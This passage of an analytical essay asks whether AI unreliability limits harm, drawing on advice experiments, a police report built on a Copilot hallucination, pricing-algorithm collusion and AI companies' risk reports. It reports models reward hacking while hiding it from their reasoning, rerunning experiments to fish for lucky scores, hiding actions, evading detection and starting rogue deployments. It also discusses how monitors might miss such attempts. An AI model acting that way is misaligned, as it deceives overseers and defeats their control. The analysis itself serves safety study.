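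These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake, because Jones and colleagues had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible. Of the students who saw only a one-line hint with no reasons, 17 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. In two earlier experiments, people were also somewhat able to recognise a falsehood on subjects they felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded them 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

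People often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, and admitting that may be the safest thing to do. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments asking 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people answered "don't know" 44 per cent of the time without access to AI, but only 3 per cent of the time when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while people's average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

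A small reward for correct answers and an equal fine for wrong ones helped a little. People asked for advice less often, and 17 per cent of their answers were correct, still well below the 28 per cent among people with no AI and no money at stake. The experiments show that bad advice can leave people worse informed and much surer of themselves than no advice would. They do not show how often models give bad advice, because the researchers chose questions that would produce it.

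Giving people more information about an AI's advice may not help them judge it. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials, and people overrode its wrong advice only 35 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the interface. Interfaces that gave more information made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

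Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 20 per cent of mammograms correctly, down from 80 per cent, while the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Training in AI use does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with fictitious cases in which 44 physicians took part after completing a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis.

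### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

On 24 October, the police gave the group a written report that said Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Cooke (2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists this as one of eight inaccuracies in the report. Somebody at the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".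 The chief constable twice denied to MPs that AI was the source before writing to them to confirm that it was.

The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, which the group made on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that a police letter of 10 October already contained information from an AI search. According to the letter, the disorder was "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities" and "people were thrown into the river". The committee does not specify which of the letter's claims came from AI. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

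The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October. Cooke thinks the commanders would still have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The IOPC, which investigates police misconduct, goes further and says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision". That can be true only of the group's second look at the ban, on the day it received the report.

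Copilot was one of several sources of error. The report also stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the disorder, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which overstated the part Maccabi's supporters had played. The force also had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were talking of arming themselves. It might well have recommended a ban without AI.

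In August 2026, the IOPC announced it was investigating five people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The harm was limited. Maccabi's supporters missed a match, and the Home Affairs Committee found serious damage to trust in the police, particularly among Birmingham's Jewish community. But the case shows how little a model has to do to contribute to harm. Copilot had no power over who could enter a football ground, but the police could recommend a ban, and the council could impose one through the ground's safety certificate.

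### Cases from medicine and war

An AI's contribution to a harmful decision is often hard to establish. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had consulted ChatGPT before making the change. The diagnosis is well documented, but the doctors could not see the conversation, so nobody can confirm what advice ChatGPT gave him.

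The best-known military case is more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they knew Lavender was wrong about one time in ten, and often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It is established that the military used the system, but the error rate and the 20-second checks are allegations, although serious ones. Lavender classified people rather than writing text, so any errors it made were not hallucinations in the usual sense.

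### False harvests in China

China's Great Leap Forward gives an idea of how much harm a believed falsehood can do. Mao Zedong launched the campaign in 1958 to industrialise the country within a few years. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced that the country had grown 375 million tonnes of grain that year, when the true figure was about 200 million.

The state based the amount of grain it took from the countryside partly on such reports. If a county reports twice its real harvest and the state takes 30 per cent of the reported amount, it takes 60 per cent of the real harvest. In 1959, the state took about 40 per cent of a national harvest that had fallen to 170 million tonnes, and China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain. Because officials believed there was a surplus, they had also reduced the area sown with grain by about 9 per cent.

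False agronomy worsened the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. Chinese planners followed the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko in teaching that plants of the same species do not compete with one another, and they ordered farmers to sow seed far more densely than usual. The crowded plants often died. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

The false reports were only one cause. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that about a third of the fall in grain output came from moving labour and other resources from farming into industry, and more than a quarter from the state taking too much grain. The state also enforced its quotas with violence. Mao did receive feedback. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the exaggerated figures, and Mao dismissed him, which gave officials even more reason to hide bad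 news.

The famine shows that a catastrophe can happen without a competent source of information. A state that could collect grain from hundreds of millions of people acted on reports that were badly wrong. The famine does not show that an AI's mistakes are likely to have such results, because no machine was involved and the officials who inflated the figures often knew they were false.

### The missile alarm of 1983

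On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system marked the alerts as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar then showed no missiles. An investigation found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as launches.

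Protection came from Petrov's understanding of how a nuclear war would probably start, not from the warning system's unreliability. His world model was better than the machine's, though he later said that he had never been certain he was right.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so people may overstate his role when they say he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. If a different officer had passed on the warning, the next check might still have stopped it, because that officer's superiors would also have learned that the radar showed nothing. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have fired in response to five reported missiles.

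### When institutions catch falsehoods

A defender of the argument from unreliability can cite Petrov to argue that institutions filter falsehoods. People made mistakes and told lies long before AI existed, so hospitals, courts and armies developed second opinions, rules of evidence and chains of command. More dangerous decisions usually have to pass more checks. If three independent checks each miss 20 per cent of falsehoods, only 0.8 per cent get past all three.

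Some evidence from real work suggests that professionals do not simply copy what an AI tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with the notes of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups of notes, which suggests that the doctors copied little from the chatbot. The comparison did not test whether they would have caught a serious error.

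The calculation for three checks assumes that the checks are independent. If all three people rely on the same false source, they may all miss the falsehood, and the second and third checks then add nothing. West Midlands Police repeated claims from its letter of 10 October in a later report, then drew on that report for its statements to the media, so anyone who compared these documents would have found that they agreed. AI could make this problem more common, because a checker who puts the same question to the same model may well get the same false answer.

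Deference also weakens checks. The Home Affairs Committee found that Birmingham's advisory group did not challenge the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke noted how many police officers attended the group's meetings and how senior they were. People may defer to AI more readily than to one another. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers.

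Haste leaves less time for checks. The police wrote their letter of 10 October a day after the group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale. The group then brought its decision forward to 16 October at Aston Villa's request, which is partly why the police had not yet consulted local Jewish representatives. But extra time may not be enough. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people followed an AI that was wrong, whether or not they were under time pressure.

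To catch a false claim, people also need something to check it against. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. People may therefore be least likely to catch false claims about secret enemy plans or the long-term effects of a new policy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

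The Birmingham police could easily have checked their claims, because they had already reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted several of them, including the one about people in the river. *The Sunday Times*, which had spoken to the Dutch police, exposed the discrepancies more than two weeks after the match. A correction that late can still fix a policy on football supporters, but it could not undo a missile launch.

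## What can an agent learn from real-world feedback without understanding?

An agent sees the results of its own actions, so it can often discover an error sooner than people or institutions, who may discover theirs too late. It can use those results to improve its next attempt even if it has no idea why the last one failed. Natural selection produced competence this way, but it took millions of generations. How far an AI system can get depends on what it retains from each trial and how many trials it can run.

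### What a system keeps from each trial

"Trial and error" can refer to at least four processes, and each carries something different from one trial to the next.

| Process | What the system keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying within one task | A record of the task, such as error messages and notes, and any access it has gained | Anything it has not saved when the task ends |
| Training by reward | Changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The trial itself, and any explanation of why it worked |
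| Evolutionary search | The best candidates so far, which serve as the starting point for new ones | The failed candidates |
| Learning while deployed | Changes to weights, tables or shared notes, made during real use | Whatever those changes overwrite |

An agent that retries a task can learn a lot from one failure, because it may learn exactly what to fix from an error message. Training by reward often provides only a score, so it needs far more trials, but its effects last and apply to every copy of the model. An evolutionary search makes progress by keeping the good candidates, so the system that proposes them doesn't have to improve.

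A system can combine these processes. The agents that broke into more than 100 websites in 2026 retried within each attack and posted what they found to a shared record, so they could learn about their targets without changes to their weights. Learning during deployment also makes earlier safety tests less useful, because the system has changed since it was tested.

### How pricing algorithms learned to overcharge

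Pricing software is the clearest economic example because researchers can use learning algorithms simple enough to inspect completely. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms selling similar products at the same cost. In each period, each firm chose one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each firm's algorithm received both firms' previous prices and its own profit. It had no model of its rival, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices.

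The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of training by reward. Each one kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimated the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the algorithm updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation)

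The learning rate, *α*, sets how much weight the latest result gets, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the firm earns 0.3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 5.04. The algorithm stores nothing else from the trial. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate.

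The table counts as a world model in the loose sense because it predicts profit, but it predicts nothing else, including the rival's next price.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all the sessions settled into stable behaviour. They measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent (ordinary competition) to 100 per cent (a perfect cartel). The average was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings, and 85 per cent in the experiment they studied most closely. With the demand they assumed, each firm in that experiment made about 44 per cent more profit than it would have under competition.

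In about half the sessions of that experiment, each algorithm ended up with the best possible response to the other. On average, imperfect responses cost the algorithms only 0.2 per cent of their payoff. This suggests that the high prices did not result from a failure to discover profitable undercutting. When one firm cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again, which made undercutting unprofitable. The extra profit mostly disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory of past prices or made future profits count for much less.

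The algorithms learned less about situations they rarely met. Averaged over all 225 situations, their choices lost them about 1.8 per cent of the possible payoff, roughly nine times the loss in the situations that arose once their behaviour had settled. This gap hardly matters in a pricing game, but it could matter a great deal if the rare situation is dangerous.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

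Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for similar effects in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers identified likely users by sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around 2017.

A station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station. They also compared stations with local competitors to stations with none.

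Assad and coauthors reported in a 2020 working paper that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The margin is only part of the price, so if a station makes 10 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase adds 2.8 cents.

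This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps stations predict demand, because a station with no competitors should then benefit too. One would expect the pattern if the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues had no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any company and could not inspect the software.

### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

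The most obvious objection is that the simulated algorithms learned very slowly. With typical settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German fuel prices change about once an hour, and at that rate settling would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices began to rise much earlier. The 2026 paper found that more advanced algorithms could learn collusive pricing much faster in the same simulated market, but only in some runs.

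A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulation first. However, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down when algorithms trained in one market were moved to another. The survey also cites work showing that Q-learning algorithms do not collude if they keep experimenting enough, and it finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

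Real competitors may also use different algorithms. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates Calvano and colleagues' result as only "weak positive" evidence. It describes an experiment in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learning algorithm instead of colluding with it.

Other research suggests that high prices require even less than Calvano and colleagues assumed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that they can arise between algorithms with no means of threatening each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices without any punishment for undercutting. These results make overcharging more plausible in real markets, but they weaken the claim that the algorithms must have learned a sophisticated strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes high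 prices from collusion, although customers pay more either way. *Learning to Charge More* explains that such pricing is generally lawful because a violation of competition law usually requires an agreement between firms.

The petrol study cannot settle the dispute because, according to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), existing market data are not enough to identify which features of the algorithms or the markets cause the higher prices. In simulations, learners with no model of their rivals can find a harmful strategy that nobody asked for, and in Germany, margins rose when competing stations adopted pricing software, but nobody has yet shown that the same process caused both.

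### When a low success rate is enough

The pricing algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of trials. A system that starts with a good deal of knowledge about its subject may need only a few dozen, as long as someone can easily test its proposals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. It compares this with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool.

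If each design had an independent 10.9 per cent chance of success, a batch of 20 would include at least one success 90 per cent of the time. With a 19 per cent chance, 11 designs would be enough. The less reliable designer therefore needs nine more tests, which matters little when the laboratory can test hundreds of designs and a failed design just doesn't bind. But binding is only an early requirement for a useful medicine, and the later tests are much slower and more expensive.

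In that test, the laboratory mainly selected the designs that worked. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a system that also used laboratory results to improve its next designs. Aptamers are short strands of genetic material that bind to a chosen molecule. Over several rounds, the share of new designs that bound rose from 0 to 42 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether existing prediction software could have replaced the laboratory. They applied 12 measures from nine programs to 1,441 candidates, and the reported scores ran from about 0.36 to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions that score 0.36 would be useful if reversed, but only laboratory results could show that they needed reversing. Laboratory feedback worked in this case even though the software's predictions failed. However, the system also used a program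 to filter out badly folded candidates before testing, so it did not rely on feedback alone.

### When experiments were not enough

Feedback helped much less in a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, worth thousands of dollars. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent method developed by people that neither model had seen.

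Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training it caused. Owen's full report puts Fable 5's technique at 2 per cent, and the summary describes it as no improvement.

These percentages measure how much of a gain each method achieved, whereas the protein hit rate counts designs that work completely. A laboratory can therefore keep one successful design and discard the 89 per cent that fail, but an AI company cannot count on seven methods that each achieve 15 per cent of a gain to add up to the whole gain, because they may all improve the same thing. The experiments were also expensive, and the models could learn from a poor score that a method had failed but not what would have worked.

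Feedback can lead an agent away from the right answer. Epoch AI also tested newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. SDPO works, so the fault was presumably in the implementation or the experiments, but the model could not have learned that from the scores alone.

Sol and Fable 5 also reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If a method has no effect but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that keeps the best result is then selecting for luck, and more trials make the problem worse unless someone repeats the winning experiment.

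### Feedback teaches what is measured

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even from feedback that is fast, easy to obtain and accurate. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any released model. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

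Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

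In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training strengthened whatever led to a high score and a low penalty. Taking a shortcut without mentioning it led to both, so the model did not need to intend to deceive anyone. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a similar mismatch in open models trained with a different penalty, for moving too far from their earlier behaviour. These models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

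The pricing algorithms, too, learned only from what their feedback measured, which was profit and not harm to customers. Nothing in their training therefore discouraged overcharging, and more trials with the same feedback would not have corrected this.

### When does learning by doing work?

These cases suggest five conditions for learning by doing:

- **Fast feedback.** At one trial a second, 850,000 trials take ten days, compared with 97 years at one an hour. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes the slower progress of AI in biology to its dependence on real laboratory work.
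- **Cheap trials.** A laboratory could afford to test 322 proteins knowing that most would fail, while each of Epoch AI's models had a fixed budget of computing for relatively expensive experiments.
- **Informative feedback.** Partial feedback helps most, as with the clicks of Simon's safe. Noisy scores can make a useless method look good.
- **Survivable failure.** The learner must be able to continue after a mistake.
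- **A stable environment.** What worked in earlier trials must keep working.

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had trouble with the last condition because each was part of the other's environment. They usually settled on a strategy only when both had almost stopped experimenting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains that an algorithm cannot learn to collude with a rival that still sets prices at random, because such a rival does not punish undercutting.

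A simulation can provide fast, cheap and harmless trials, but what an agent learns there is only as accurate as the simulation. So someone still needs an accurate world model, even if it is the engineer who builds the simulation rather than the agent. The exception is when the thing being simulated is something people can copy exactly, such as software.

Prior understanding can also reduce the number of trials an agent needs, so it matters more when the agent gets only a few. A Q-learning algorithm that sets prices starts with almost no information and has to try each price many times, but a language model may recognise an error message and fix the problem on its second attempt.

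### Which harmful aims meet the conditions?

Some harmful aims suit learning by doing much better than others, as this rough comparison shows.

| Aim | Feedback | Cost of failure to the learner | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack software on a private copy | Fast and usually clear | Almost none | Good until someone repairs the flaw |
| Deceive people with mass messages | Replies and payments, within minutes or days | Usually small | Recipients and filters adapt |
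| Charge customers too much | Profit from each sale | Small | Competitors adapt |
| Develop a biological weapon | Slow, with no safe test of its full effect | High | Public health measures adapt |
| Take lasting control of humanity | None on the complete plan before the real attempt | Probably final | Governments and companies react |

Attacking software meets the conditions best, and AI models are already very good at it. OpenAI reported scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from trial and error, but trial and error suits the task well because an attack on a test machine either works or fails.

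Mass deception meets most of the conditions, but the feedback it produces can be misleading. An agent can quickly learn which messages people click on. Learning whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs is much harder, and predicting whether changed beliefs would bring down a government is harder still. An agent trained on clicks could become excellent at getting attention without getting closer to a political aim.

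Overcharging could do a lot of damage without any dramatic failure. An extra cent on each of 100 billion litres of fuel would cost buyers a billion dollars. But this harm would be far less severe than mass death, since the money would go to sellers rather than being destroyed, and regulators would have years to notice.

The argument from unreliability is strongest for aims in the last two rows. OpenAI relies on part of this argument in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, writing that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. If an attacker can repeat a step in private until it works, a barrier at that step offers little protection, and safety depends on the steps the attacker can take only once.

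An agent that could never practise a whole plan could still practise parts of it separately, such as breaking into computers, earning money and persuading people. But combining the parts could create problems that this practice would not reveal. For example, a plan that makes governments cooperate against the agent would change the conditions under which it had learned every part.

An agent can cause serious harm while learning if its mistakes kill people but leave it intact. An agent that controlled a power network might try a new setting, cause a blackout and receive clear feedback within seconds. It could then restore the old setting and do better next time, but that would not help a hospital patient who had died when the power failed. The experiment would do the agent little harm, so an agent that learned only from harm to itself would have little reason to avoid it.

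## Do failed attempts give defenders enough warning?

The argument from unreliability is strongest when an attacker gets only a few attempts. An attacker trying to do very great harm usually faces people who are on their guard. They notice failed attempts, fix the weakness, warn one another and remove the attacker. Each attempt therefore needs a good chance of working, so the attacker must be able to predict how its targets and their defenders will behave.

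Suppose defenders shut an attacker out after its third failure. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If better knowledge raises the chance per attempt to 30 per cent, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need 107 attempts instead of three to do as well.

Current agents also seem to be bad at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection 52 per cent of the time. At that rate, a campaign that needed ten independent evasions would go unnoticed about 0.14 per cent of the time. This version of the argument holds even if agents are excellent hackers, as long as they sometimes make visible mistakes.

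Stopping an attacker after a failed attempt is hard, because defenders have to notice the failure, recognise it as an attack, and act before the next attempt. If they notice half of all failures, recognise a third of those as attacks, and stop the attacker in half of those cases, they stop the attacker after only about 8 per cent of failures. At that rate, an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would still succeed more often than not.

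### Five years of failures in Japan

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of an incompetent attacker that kept trying. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. The group was wealthy and had trained scientists among its members. All its candidates lost in the February 1990 parliamentary election, and that spring members drove around the Tokyo area releasing what they believed was a deadly toxin. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

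The group tried again with biological agents in 1993, and again failed. That summer, members released anthrax bacteria from the roof of the group's building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained to the local authorities about a foul smell. When the group refused to let officials inspect the building, the officials took a sample of fluid from outside. Years later, scientists found that the stored sample contained a strain of anthrax bacteria that does not cause disease. Hiroshi Takahashi and colleagues described the episode in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2004.

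Aum then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and at first failed with that too. In late 1993, it twice tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group but instead poisoned one of its own members. On 27 June 1994, it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were due to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020, and thousands needed medical treatment.

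### Why the warnings did not stop Aum

Many of Aum's failures left noticeable signs, but people misread them. Neighbours in Kameido reported a smell, and the authorities treated it only as an odour problem. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man whose wife had been badly injured in it. Over the following weeks, people living near the group's main compound also complained of fumes. Police scientists found traces of sarin in soil from the area in November 1994, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after the subway attack. Japan then had no law against making sarin, and the police were wary of investigating a religious organisation.

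Aum's failed attacks seem to have put it in little danger of being stopped. A 1998 *New York Times* investigation counted nine biological attacks. If each failure had carried an independent 28 per cent chance of getting the group stopped, it would have survived all nine only 5 per cent of the time, so the true chance was probably lower. But this estimate is biased towards groups that survived. Historians study Aum closely because it went on to kill people, and a group that the police had broken up after its first failure would be far less famous.

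In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Richard Danzig and colleagues drew on interviews with imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo. They found that repeated accidents did not deter the group's leaders, and that its strict hierarchy distorted its judgement of its own weapons. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which surviving earlier pulls of the trigger does not make the next one safe. On this view, a run of failures does not prove that an attacker is harmless.

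This history also supports the sceptics. Errors kept the death toll far below what the group wanted. Its biological attacks killed nobody, and its factory for producing sarin in bulk never worked as intended. Repeated attempts did not make the biological weapons effective, and the group moved to a different kind of weapon.

Even a slow and confused police investigation did some good. After the newspaper report, Aum destroyed much of what it had made. When it learned that a raid was coming, it attacked the subway to try to disrupt the investigation. It used an impure batch, made in a hurry, and released it crudely. Danzig and colleagues concluded that even the expectation of police action badly disrupted the group's programmes. The threat of discovery may have brought the attack forward, but it also made the attack much weaker.

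Aum never caused a catastrophe on the scale of mass death, although its subway attack would probably have passed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Aum's history shows that an attacker with bizarre beliefs and poor technique can survive years of failure when defenders aren't looking for it, but it is weaker evidence about defenders who are looking. AI companies keep records of what their agents do and can search them afterwards, which the Tokyo police could not do with Aum. They can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so a failure that is rare in any one copy may soon happen often.

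### How risk assessors rely on unreliability

Some careful assessments of AI risk depend on a version of the detection argument. METR (2026) applied it to AI companies' own agents in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. METR found it plausible that agents could start a small rogue deployment, but not one robust enough to survive the company's efforts to shut it down.

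So METR relied on companies being able to stop agents from misbehaving, not on agents being unable to misbehave. It expected this reassurance to weaken, and wrote in its June progress report that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a "very low", but not negligible, risk that Anthropic's models would misbehave autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) was most confident in its assessment of harms that would require a model to work very reliably for a long time while evading detection. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cited models' "limited reliability on complex tasks" as part of the case for safety.

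When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it still rated the risk very low, but higher than for previous models. The company had seen the model take actions it shouldn't in order to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, hidden what they were doing.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It later explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. The incidents had made it less sure of its reasons for thinking a catastrophe was unlikely, but it had not identified a new way for a model to cause one.

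Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a stronger model in internal use, and that the most concrete tests it had relied on no longer registered increases in what its models could do. This adds to the doubt, because assessors can't rely on a model's unreliability for long if their tests can't measure it.

### A chain of defences can also break

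The August report sets out the detection argument in detail for threats that Anthropic thinks it could reverse. A model trying to cause harm would probably make several attempts, many of them would take place where Anthropic monitors its models, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. The sceptics' multiplication of probabilities applies to defenders as well as attackers. If each of these four statements has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all four are true.

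The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the detection step in particular. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to search its records. He accepts most of the report's conclusions about present models and agrees that "low" is the right rating, but this history makes him question whether Anthropic would notice something worse.

He also points out that the warning might not look unusual. Companies already see models take shortcuts and exceed their instructions, and they tolerate some of this. An attempt at something much more serious might look like the same behavior. The smell in Kameido was a warning of this kind, since it had many innocent explanations and nobody considered the real one.

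Another objection is that Anthropic's main threat model covers a model that deliberately abuses its access, but leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Thezvi argues that most of the damage in the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to the agents' goals. An agent that isn't trying to sabotage anything has no sabotage plan for a monitor to uncover, though its individual actions may be easy to see.

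Anthropic responds to many of these doubts by saying that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade its oversight. Its tests suggest that models are poor at disguising their actions and at complicated reasoning that does not appear in their written thoughts. Thezvi thinks this is probably true for now. But as Anthropic acknowledges, several of its other claims would fail if this one did, and a model that could hide its abilities might also hide them during the tests.

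### More capable attackers give fewer warnings

The detection argument weakens as models improve, because they fail fewer times before they succeed. If nobody stops it, an attacker whose independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success will fail nine times on average before its first success. At 50 per cent it will fail once on average, and at 90 per cent it will usually succeed on its first attempt.

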